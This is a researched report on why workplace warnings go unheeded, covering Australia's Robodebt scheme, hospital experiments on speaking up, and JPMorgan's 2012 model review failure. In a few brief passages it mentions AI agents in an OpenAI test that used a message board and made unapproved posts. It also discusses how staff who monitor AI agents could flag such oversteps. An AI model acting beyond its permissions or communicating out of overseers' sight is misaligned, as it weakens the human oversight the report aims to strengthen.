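- At 1 pm Andrew Whitecross of DSS told Withnell by telephone that averaging could not, without more evidence, show that anyone had received too much. By Whitecross's account, which nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute this. He said that DHS lacked the staff to gather the evidence and would not make the savings if it excluded the doubtful cases.
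- At 3.38 pm Michelle Poel, an assistant director in DHS, drafted a question to the department's lawyers about whether anything prevented it from applying averaged income. Twelve minutes later Jason Ryman, whose approval she needed, told her to hold off because he thought they were "very safe".
- At 4.27 pm Withnell sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a new description of the proposal. It no longer mentioned averaging or any need for new legislation.
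- At 5.37 pm Golightly sent it on to Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, who replied an hour later that the brief was looking "much more 'punchy'".

DHS's lawyers had given advice on the project eight days earlier. They answered the three questions they were asked, none of which was whether averaging was lawful.

DSS pressed for its warning to be restored, and the brief that reached Morrison in February said that the scheme would need a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on that change. The Royal Commission found that less than two weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet left out averaging, stated that no legislation was required and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

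DSS let this pass because Withnell had told Kimber and another DSS official that the system would not use averaging. He knew it would, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that he had intentionally misled them. Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, signed the proposal, and a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. DSS never again had as simple a way to stop the scheme as withholding Pratt's signature. Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary who had objected in January, did not check afterwards whether DHS kept its word.

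### Compliance officers report false debts

Compliance officers still handled some cases and could see an averaged debt on the same screen as evidence contradicting it. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, lists the warnings of one such officer, Colleen Taylor, who worked in Queensland. Early in 2016 Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called a fraudulent act. In February 2017 she emailed Campbell, the head of the department, directly. She feared that someone was misleading Campbell, and told her of "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts.

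Taylor had no access to the legal advice, but she reached much the same conclusion as Mason by comparing the debts with the files. Her email also contradicted the department's public claim at the time that the system had not changed. Averaging continued, and Taylor left in July 2017. The Canberra Times reports that she retired from a public service she considered callously indifferent to the people it served.

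In September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week. The problems were public by December and January, when the press carried many stories of people with demonstrably false debts, and a report of a young man's suicide. According to DHS's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

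DHS paused the online system for repairs in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, opened an inquiry. DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or court ruling. According to the Royal Commission, DSS gave the Ombudsman this opinion but withheld the 2014 one. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said DHS had since met the objection by letting people correct their figures. This was untrue, because the original proposal had also allowed corrections.

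The Ombudsman's report that April did not question the legal basis of averaging and concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. DHS staff had contributed a good deal to the text. The system resumed, and ministers and officials then cited the report against every critic. The flawed outside review was probably worse than none, because officials could also use it to answer any staff who raised the matter again.

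Recipients could also challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS thought these rulings were wrong. Its agreement with DSS required it to refer such cases so that DSS could consider an appeal, but DHS did not refer them. It corrected the individual debts as the tribunal directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal might have produced a ruling that DHS could not ignore. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's success did little to help others. Mason had written in 2014 that DSS could not let such a debt reach a tribunal, but DHS found that it could, because losing a case affected only that one debt.

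Other specialists raised the alarm from 2017 onwards, as Macdonald's list and the Royal Commission's overview record.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The tax office asked DHS to stop using its data until DHS gave an assurance about how it used them | A DHS officer | DHS went on averaging |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, told a legal conference that averaging was unlawful | DHS's general counsel, who sent Campbell a summary | DHS went on averaging |
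| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | DSS | DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not establish the debt in a Federal Court case | DHS | It recalculated that person's debt as zero and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not, without more, prove a debt | DHS | The government abandoned averaging in November |

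The government announced the end of averaging on 19 November 2019, just over five years after Mason's email. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts.

### Why the warnings failed

The Royal Commission found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, a rushed introduction, and public servants who would go to great lengths to deliver the savings ministers wanted. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the legal problem. These findings fit together because an honest answer to the legal question would have ended the project and its savings, which gave officials a strong reason not to ask. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received their money, an obstacle Whitecross called "pretty fatal" in January 2015.

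Officials avoided asking for legal advice in several ways, none of which required overruling a lawyer. Ryman held back a question to the lawyers, and DSS left an unwelcome draft unfinished. A checklist attached to an early version of the proposal recorded that someone had assessed the legal risk, although the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any DHS lawyer had been consulted. The commission also describes the branch that designed the scheme as profoundly ignorant of welfare law, which makes some of the staff's confidence look more like incompetence than deceit. But one of their own documents from December 2014 recorded that smoothing made debts 13.06% larger, which suggested that some of the money was not owed.

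Managers also put pressure on staff. The anti-corruption commission blames Golightly for unreasonably pushing her staff to meet a timetable that left no room for the concerns they had raised. At a more junior level, a former compliance officer who gave evidence under the name Craig Simpson described a "total obsession" with performance indicators and said managers effectively told staff with concerns to "shut up", according to a news report of the hearing, *Robodebt royal commission*. He is one witness, and he had left the job by the end of 2015, but official inquiries into the conduct of public servants reached a similar conclusion in September 2024. According to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024), they found that employees felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating, and that colleagues often saw criticism as an attempt to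 delay government policy.

Even a compliance officer who was willing to risk her job could not have enforced the law. Taylor could object to a file in front of her, but the system raised most debts without involving an officer, and her supervisor had no authority to suspend it either. At OpenAI, it was unclear who was responsible for handling a warning about the agents. Under Robodebt, responsibilities were clear on paper. DSS was in charge of the law and DHS was in charge of the system, but the people who knew the law could only advise the people who could turn the system off. Some banks give the staff who review their financial models the power to block one. Nobody at DSS below its head had a comparable power, and after March 2015 its head would have had to reopen a Cabinet decision to use it.

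In practice, an employee who objects that a system exceeds a legal limit is making a legal claim, and only the agreement of the organisation's lawyers counts. This makes the limit harder to defend than it should be, even though no manager can waive it as they could a company's own rule. Taylor warned a supervisor, a help desk and the head of the department, but nobody is known to have put her claim to a lawyer and sent her the answer.

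### The officials' defence

Senior officials and ministers mostly defended themselves by saying they had relied on others. Campbell told the Royal Commission that she "did not notice" the change to the brief and that ministers had not pressured her to make it (The New Daily, *Top bureaucrat Kathryn Campbell ‘did not notice’ major robodebt change*, 2023). She had earlier admitted a "lack of curiosity" about the legislation and said she never asked for details of the legal advice (InDaily, *Senior bureaucrat’s ‘lack of curiosity’ over robodebt legality*, 2022).

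The emails make this hard to accept in full. A week before the change, Campbell received a draft which said that the proposal might need new legislation. At 3.59 pm on 22 January she received another that described averaging and the legal constraints on DHS, and at 5.37 pm she received the version without that description. She read it closely enough to spot a year mistyped as 2103, and joked about being "detail obsessed". She could still have missed the deletion, and a passing reference to the legal limits remained in the copy that went to DSS the next morning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that she had not acted corruptly, but the earlier drafts gave her good reason to ask why the legal problem was no longer described.

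Morrison has a stronger defence. He knew in February 2015 that the scheme needed a change in the law, but a proposal in his name in March stated that it did not. He said he had relied on his department's signature and the Finance Department's summary. The anti-corruption commission accepted this, noting that the scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio and that ministers on the committee seldom read past the summaries. The Royal Commission had judged him more severely because he did nothing to ensure that the departments did the legislative work he had approved. His reliance may have been normal for a minister, but if so, the normal process made nobody responsible for asking why, within weeks, the proposal no longer required a change in the law.

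For a time Wilson had the strongest defence of all. In January 2015 she had told colleagues that she would need "very strong advice" before accepting the proposal, and she dropped her objection only after DHS assured her that it would not use averaging. By 2017 she knew the assurance had been false. She could have told the Ombudsman this, which would have embarrassed mainly DHS. Instead she supported DHS's claim that the scheme was lawful, and the anti-corruption commission found she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

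DSS had relied on DHS's description of the system, and ministers had relied on both departments. The Ombudsman relied on what the departments told him, and from April 2017 the departments relied on the Ombudsman. Nobody asked an independent lawyer whether the scheme was lawful until 2018. The anti-corruption commission thinks it very likely that, with competent independent advice in early 2015, the scheme would have gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all.

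### What happened to the people involved

No one heeded Taylor's warnings, and she retired. About five years later, under a different government, a minister called her "a true Australian legend" in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Macdonald records no penalty against Mason, Kimber or Whitecross, whose objections were part of their normal work. But Macdonald also notes that other public servants told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and that some had left the service.

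Campbell went on to head DSS and then took a Defence post at A$900,000 a year. The government stood her down without pay three days after the Royal Commission reported, and she resigned, according to SBS's *First to go*. In 2024 the conduct inquiries found that Campbell had breached the public service's code 12 times and that Renée Leon, her successor at DHS, had breached it 13 times. Leon had asked the department's chief counsel in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful. For six years, any colleague who compared Taylor's career with Campbell's would have concluded that speaking up was bad for a career.

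The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered after an official inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on this evidence, because their most important admissions cannot be used in a criminal court.

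The welfare recipients had settled a class action, and received about A$112 million in 2022, before the Royal Commission uncovered what officials had known. Their lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power. The judge approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, so no court will try that allegation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million. With costs, the settlement comes to A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

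### Repairs to the process

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which address the points where warnings about the scheme went no further. It recommended that every new spending proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet with the proposal. It also said that departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, and that the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level rulings on welfare. Officials told the anti-corruption commission that, by February 2026, the government had implemented the rules on budget proposals and most of those on legal practice.

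The rule about attaching the advice is the most valuable of these. Requiring only a statement about legislation would have achieved little, since the 2015 proposal contained one and it was false. If Mason's and Jordan's emails had been attached to that proposal, ministers would have found them much harder to overlook.

The recommendations are weaker for someone in Taylor's position. They call for "genuine and receptive consultation" with front-line staff on new programmes, and for management to review and respond to what staff report, but they set no deadline for this like the three-month one for lawyers' drafts. They do not require a legal answer when an employee says the work is unlawful, or let anyone suspend a system while the lawyers look into it.

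## Hospital teams: experiments on speaking up to a superior

The best experimental evidence on what leads a junior person to challenge a superior comes from hospitals. Researchers there can stage an operation, have the surgeon make the same mistake in front of dozens of trainees, and vary only how the surgeon treats each trainee beforehand. Nobody can rerun Robodebt in this way to find out whether Colleen Taylor's warnings would have stopped it under a more receptive department head.

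Juniors in real hospitals often see mistakes. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of healthcare students in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, included 771 who had worked in clinical settings. In the previous month, 88.3% of them had a concern about patient safety, and 68.9% stopped a colleague's mistake before it happened. Over a third kept quiet when they saw a risk.

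### Why better-led units reported more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working independently of her counted each unit's errors by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. Meanwhile, she surveyed the staff about their unit and its nurse manager.

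Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and units with better-rated managers tended to have higher rates. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the units in the same order.

Edmondson concluded that units with good managers had higher recorded error rates because their nurses were more willing to report errors, not because they were more careless. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking supported Edmondson's conclusion because it closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with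 staff, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

The other reason was how the investigators learned of each error. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If the well-led units had really made many more errors, chart review should have found more of them too.

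Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. She did not claim that open units make fewer errors. But her results give managers a strong reason to distrust a low count of reports, which may mean that little is going wrong or that staff are keeping quiet. Praising a team for a low count also gives staff a reason to report less.

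To tell the two apart, an organisation needs a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Hospitals can get one from chart review. A company that runs AI agents could have auditors read a sample of the agents' logs and compare the oversteps they find with those staff flagged. A large gap would mean that staff had missed the problems or had not reported them. *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement SAFE Loop* describes a trial designed along these lines for 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The trial aims to raise the rate at which nurses report serious drug incidents while reducing the incidents themselves, so a rise in reports would not count as a failure.

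### Psychological safety

The open units had psychological safety. The standard definition, from Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), is a belief shared by the members of a team that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members expect that colleagues will not embarrass, reject or punish them for asking a question, admitting a mistake or objecting. Psychological safety differs from friendliness, since a close group may suppress disagreement, and it does not require low standards.

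Psychological safety can vary a good deal between wards of the same hospital, because it depends heavily on each ward's doctors and nurse managers. A chief executive's promise to welcome bad news is therefore weak evidence that any one team feels safe speaking up.

It is less clear that psychological safety protects patients. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures, such as infections or recorded errors. Five reported a significant link, but these links varied too much for the reviewers to draw a clear conclusion. This is partly because error reports are hard to interpret, as Edmondson found in 1996. One of the nine studies found fewer reported errors where psychological safety was higher, which might mean that those teams had learned from earlier mistakes or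 that they had stopped filing reports.

Montgomery and colleagues also describe research in a cancer radiotherapy department where doctors felt safest, but other professions were more likely to use the incident reporting system. Perhaps the doctors could get a problem fixed by mentioning it to someone. If so, a formal channel is most useful to people who feel least able to speak directly, and an organisation should not drop it because its senior staff find conversation easier.

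### Leaders who ask for objections

Edmondson later studied, with Ingrid Nembhard, what leaders do to make speaking up feel safe. Their paper *Making it safe* (2006) uses the term "leader inclusiveness" for words and actions that invite contributions from others and show appreciation for them. They argue that both parts are necessary, because without an invitation staff assume that their opinions are still unwanted, and an invitation soon loses its effect if the leader reacts badly to what staff say.

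Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap between doctors and the others was smaller in units whose doctors asked for other professions' input. They left out the doctors' ratings of their own inclusiveness, reasoning that senior people may consider themselves welcoming when their staff would disagree. The same caution applies to any company that asks its managers whether their teams can speak freely.

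The survey cannot show that the invitations caused the difference. Nurses who already feel safe may judge their doctors more kindly, and confident nurses may prompt doctors to ask them more questions. The survey also measured how safe people felt, whereas the trials that followed recorded whether participants challenged anyone.

### An encouraging surgeon and a discouraging one

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) is the clearest test of how a superior's behaviour affects speaking up. The researchers taught 55 medical students to burn tissue and then cut it on a surgical simulator. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon made encouraging remarks to 28 randomly chosen students, such as "Your opinion is important," and discouraging remarks to the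 other 27, such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

Later in the operation, the surgeon told the student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. Personality tests showed no significant difference between the groups.

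A few remarks evidently made a large difference, but the trial was small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points. No group had a neutral surgeon, so the trial cannot show whether encouragement made students more likely to speak up or discouragement made them less likely to. If discouragement had the larger effect, hospitals would gain most by dealing with their rudest surgeons.

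### Training the person who should speak up

Hospitals more often try to train the person who should object. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated case, and the other 36, the comparison group, took it afterwards. The case gave them three occasions to speak up, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference on any of the three.

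The anaesthetists' own accounts help explain this. The most common hurdles they mentioned included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. A workshop can teach someone how to phrase an objection, but it cannot settle whether the objection is right or change how a surgeon will react. The anaesthetists did find it useful to have a set formula for speaking up and to get a second opinion, which an employer can arrange fairly easily.

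Other trials of training have had mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes an earlier workshop by Pian-Smith and colleagues, after which anaesthetists spoke up more. But the researchers had told them they would have chances to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores. A 2026 review, *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, includes a randomised Swiss trial with 54 operating-room staff in simulation training and 31 in video training. Neither type of training significantly improved psychological safety, although the simulation group reported more willingness to speak up.

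Together, these trials favour changing the superior's behaviour first, but they do not prove that this is the better use of resources, because none compared the two approaches directly. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues tested students, while the Boston anaesthetists were experienced specialists with settled habits, and a trial of 71 people could have missed a modest benefit. The surgeon in the first trial was also following a script, and it is harder to get real surgeons to behave that way every day.

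### A pause for questions in real operations

Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, tried to make inviting questions and concerns part of surgeons' routine. At three Swiss hospitals, the lead surgeon paused at least once during each operation and called the team to the table. The surgeon explained how the operation was going, what came next and what might go wrong, then asked for questions or concerns. This usually took 30 to 90 seconds. After each operation, the staff rated how freely they could have raised an issue, from 1 (with great hesitation) to 7 (with none). The researchers compared 165 operations before the change with 206 after it.

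| Role | Ease of speaking up before | Ease of speaking up with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub technicians, who assist at the table | 5.91 | 6.28 |
| Anaesthesia staff | 5.75 | 6.09 |
| Circulating staff, who work away from the table | 5.81 | 6.09 |
| Residents, who are doctors in training | 6.07 | 6.06 |

The gains are small and reflect what people said they could have done. Since this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed in the meantime. Surgeons carried out the pause in 96% of operations, but a researcher was in the room, and the figure would probably be lower without one. The residents' scores did not change, perhaps because they were already high.

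The pause also made anaesthesia and circulating staff, who often cannot see what the surgeon is doing, feel much better informed, which may explain some of their new confidence. The same could be true of a team testing AI agents. If the person in charge stops at set points to explain what the agents are supposed to be doing and asks whether anyone has seen them do anything else, junior colleagues have an invitation to speak up and a standard for judging what they have seen.

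Superiors can also learn to recognise a hesitant warning. In an obstetric simulation reported in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, staff with little authority tended to hint at a leader's poor decisions or say nothing, most often, they said, because the patient was awake and could hear them. Training them to object bluntly would go against a sensible instinct, and less of that training would be needed if leaders treated hints as possible warnings.

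### When the superior listens and refuses

A clear objection to an approachable superior may still fail. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient at a large American teaching hospital whose heart tracing showed that the drug dofetilide would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists recognised the danger and emphatically warned the cardiologist. The cardiologist insisted on the drug, and the patient received it and then developed a life-threatening heart rhythm.

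These staff saw and understood the danger, but they reported it to the person whose decision they were disputing. They had no clear way to reach anyone who could overrule the cardiologist in time, and the hospital's review identified this as the root cause. Sur and colleagues' account does not mention how anyone treated the staff afterwards. At OpenAI, the employees who emailed executives about monitoring had a similar problem, since the executives who replied were also defending the release schedule.

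The hospital drew up a list of senior people, with telephone numbers, whom bedside staff could call when a doctor would not listen. Sur and colleagues later surveyed the nursing staff. Of the 128 who replied, 89 had feared that a clinician's actions could harm a patient, and 48 of those had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact other than that clinician and their own supervisor. After the list had been in use for a year, 47% of respondents were still unsure how to use it. The copies on the walls left out the telephone numbers, which only supervisors carried. Only about 9% of the staff responded, so the percentages are rough, but leaving out the telephone numbers was clearly a flaw in an emergency procedure.

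A list of contacts and a welcoming superior solve different problems. *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, a 2026 survey study, similarly argues that better psychological safety may not by itself lead nurses to speak up more, and that hospitals should combine it with clear reporting routes, rules against retaliation and prompt answers.

### Applying the results to staff who watch AI systems

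These experiments mostly test whether juniors speak up about errors they can recognise, which is their most serious limit when applied to AI. The medical students had just learned to burn before cutting, so they could tell that the surgeon's instruction was wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such simple rule in June, when they found agents using a message board and advised that the test could continue. If they saw nothing wrong, a more encouraging manager would have made little difference. A ban on messages between isolated agents would have been as easy to apply as the students' rule.

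Even when people recognise a breach, they may not think it worth mentioning. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, between 45% and 96% of cancer doctors and nurses said they would speak up about errors described to them, depending on the situation. They were least likely to speak up when a colleague failed to disinfect their hands. An AI agent's unapproved forum post is more like that lapse than a surgical error, so staff may not think it worth mentioning either.

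The students could also stop the mistake for the moment by refusing, because the surgeon needed them to make the cut. AI staff often lack this advantage, because an AI agent keeps working while an employee argues with a manager about it. The employee therefore needs the authority to stop the agent, or quick access to someone who has it.

The next most important limit is the lack of any real career risk, which probably makes people bolder in simulations than they would be at work. Even so, 19 of the 27 discouraged students failed to speak up in an exercise where no patient could be hurt and they had little to lose by objecting. In *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, based on interviews with 17 health professionals, some participants, mostly residents, described speaking up as a threat to their professional survival. An engineer whose manager also decides their appraisal has a similar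 worry, and a kind remark at the start of a meeting may not outweigh it. Aviation offers partial legal immunity to some people who report, which protects them more than any manager's encouragement can.

An experiment that lasts one operation cannot show whether people still speak up after a superior has thanked them several times and changed nothing. This makes the simulations less applicable to a concern like Taylor's, which she raised repeatedly over about a year. Their shortness matters less when someone has to stop a test within minutes, since that is also a single decision under pressure.

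## Bank model reviewers: independence, knowledge and the power to block

Large American banks employ model reviewers, or validators, to examine and challenge the mathematical models that the banks use to price loans or measure risk. Some banks let nobody use a model until the reviewers approve it. Objecting is part of a reviewer's job, so it should take less courage than a junior doctor needs to step outside their usual role and challenge a surgeon. JPMorgan Chase had such reviewers in January 2012, but they approved a flawed model that understated the risk of trades on which the bank lost about US$6 billion.

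### What makes a challenge effective

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how banks should review models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A model can do harm if it is wrong, or if it is sound but someone uses it for a purpose it was not built for.

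The supervisors' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. It depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have the right incentives if they neither built the model nor use it, and if their pay and appraisals depend on the quality of their reviews. Otherwise they may be too lenient with a model that benefits them. The supervisors warned that a model's users seldom challenge a result that gives them an advantage, and may conclude from good results that the model is safe.

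A competent reviewer knows both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. A validation manager interviewed by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, looks for people "at the same level" as the developers they will challenge. A less expert reviewer has to rely on the developer's own account of the model, and the American supervisors said that account should never be the only basis for a review.

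Influence comes from formal authority, rank and support from senior managers. Without it, a correct review changes nothing. The Australian officials who advised against Robodebt's income averaging had the knowledge but lacked this influence. The supervisors suggested judging influence by looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model, or its use, because of a review. An AI company could similarly be asked which launches or tests its safety team has delayed.

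Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant flaws in a model was to bar or tightly restrict its use until the flaws were fixed, and to reject the model if they were too severe to fix. Reviewers were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, but each bank decided who had the final say.

Even with that authority, rejecting a colleague's work is unpleasant. A validator writing in GARP's *Model validation need not be a blood sport* warns that reviewers "can be cast as villains" and that clients may disregard a negative report. The validator hates failing models, partly because a bad verdict can put the developers' jobs at risk, and separate reporting lines do little to reduce that reluctance.

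### Three lines of defence

Many banks divide the work of controlling risk into "three lines of defence", which Protiviti (2016), a consultancy, describes as follows:

- The business manages the risks it takes. In a trading office, this means the traders and their managers.
- Risk control, which is independent of the business, sets the rules for risk decisions. Model reviewers usually belong here.
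- Internal audit tests whether the rules are adequate and whether people follow them.

A common objection is that each group may check less carefully because the others exist. Traders may expect reviewers to catch mistakes, while reviewers accept the traders' assurances. Auditors may then confirm that a review took place without asking whether it was any good. The bank then has three approvals that all depend on one person's spreadsheet. Robodebt depended on a similar chain of assurances.

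The groups have to rely on each other to some extent, because auditors who rebuilt every model would become a second risk department. But each group needs to make at least one check that does not depend on another group's word. JPMorgan's experience in 2012 shows how easily every group can skip that check.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The press called one trader, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move the market. The portfolio grew from US$51 billion at the end of 2011 to US$157 billion three months later, according to a bank document in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

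JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank calculated VaR at 95% confidence, so a VaR of US$100 million meant that the bank expected the office to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

In mid-January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of US$125 million. Under the bank's rules, a unit over its limit had to start reducing its exposure immediately, unless everyone who had set or accepted the limit approved an exception. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer raised the limit to US$140 million until the end of the month.

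The investment office wanted a more lasting solution, and one of its own specialists had built a new VaR model. The model needed approval from the bank's Model Review Group. In a January email that the Senate investigators published, a member of staff wrote of the need to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (the bank's quantitative researchers). A later email gave an estimate of about US$76 million for the office's VaR under the new model, compared with the more than US$115 million it was then reporting. Its writer expected approval on the Monday, after which "limit issues should therefore cease".

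The reviewers approved the model that Monday, 30 January. The office's reported VaR fell from US$132 million to US$66 million without the traders having to sell anything.

### Why the reviewers did not block it

JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers had seen some of the model's weaknesses. They knew that staff calculated the VaR on spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone", according to the finance magazine CFO. They also had only limited tests of the model against past results. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation, which it never did. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

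They did not know that a spreadsheet contained an arithmetic mistake. To measure how much a rate had changed, it was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 4% to 6%, dividing the two-point change by the average, 5, gives 40%, while dividing by the sum, 10, gives 20%. The mistake halved the measured movement, which the task force thought had probably lowered the VaR. More thorough testing might well have exposed it. The model's developer had never built a VaR model and had asked for more support than he received.

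The reviewers had the formal power to stop the model, because the office needed their approval. They also recognised that the spreadsheets were a hazard. But refusing would have kept the office above its limit and under orders to cut its positions, or forced senior executives to grant another exception. Approving the model with a condition probably looked like a reasonable compromise. It would have been a better one if the approval had expired when the office failed to meet the condition.

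In the reviewers' defence, the office had begun work on the model in 2011, before the breach, and people there sincerely thought the old model overstated the risk. A better model may well produce a lower figure, but reviewers have reason to test a new model for longer when the people bound by a limit are pressing for it and it halves the result. The 2011 guidance, already nine months old, recommended comparing both the original and the adjusted model with actual results. JPMorgan could have kept using the old model for the limit during that comparison.

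Nobody else made up for the weak review. Some of the investment office's own risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, according to CFO, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job. The task force also found that the risk managers saw themselves as users of the model, with little responsibility for whether it worked. They relied on the approval of reviewers who were themselves relying on the office to repair the spreadsheets. The board's review committee later recommended giving internal audit more risk expertise and having it examine the risk department more systematically, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013).

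It is less certain that a refusal would have prevented the loss. The traders were still adding to their positions in March, so a VaR limit that forced them to shrink the portfolio in February could have saved a great deal of money. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and the traders did not cut back in response. In late March, Ina Drew, the head of the office, finally ordered them to stop trading.

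### The trader's warning

The traders had information that would have helped the reviewers. At the end of January, Iksil wrote to his manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". He proposed leaving the portfolio alone to "let the book simply die", and asked what he should do. Martin-Artajo ran the strategy that Iksil was questioning. The reviewers were deciding on the new model at about the same time, but nothing in the bank's procedures brought Iksil's doubts to them.

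Iksil was not a straightforward dissenter, since he kept trading and later joined conversations about how to value the positions as losses grew. In March he told a colleague that he expected to be "hauled over the coals" for the losses. He left the bank that year, and American prosecutors agreed not to charge him in return for his cooperation. No public account describes a model reviewer who objected to the approval, so the case is no evidence of how JPMorgan would have treated one.

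The bank found the model's flaws in May and went back to the old model. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" as poor. The bank replaced the managers responsible, reclaimed pay from those most directly involved and halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to US$11.5 million. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said the bank had also strengthened the model review group, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*.

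The board also decided that its risk committee must agree before the bank hires or fires the chief risk officer. This makes it harder for a chief executive to remove the most senior person whose job is to object. It does not directly protect a junior reviewer, whose appraisal and promotion still depend on managers further down.

### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 document on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

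| Matter | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
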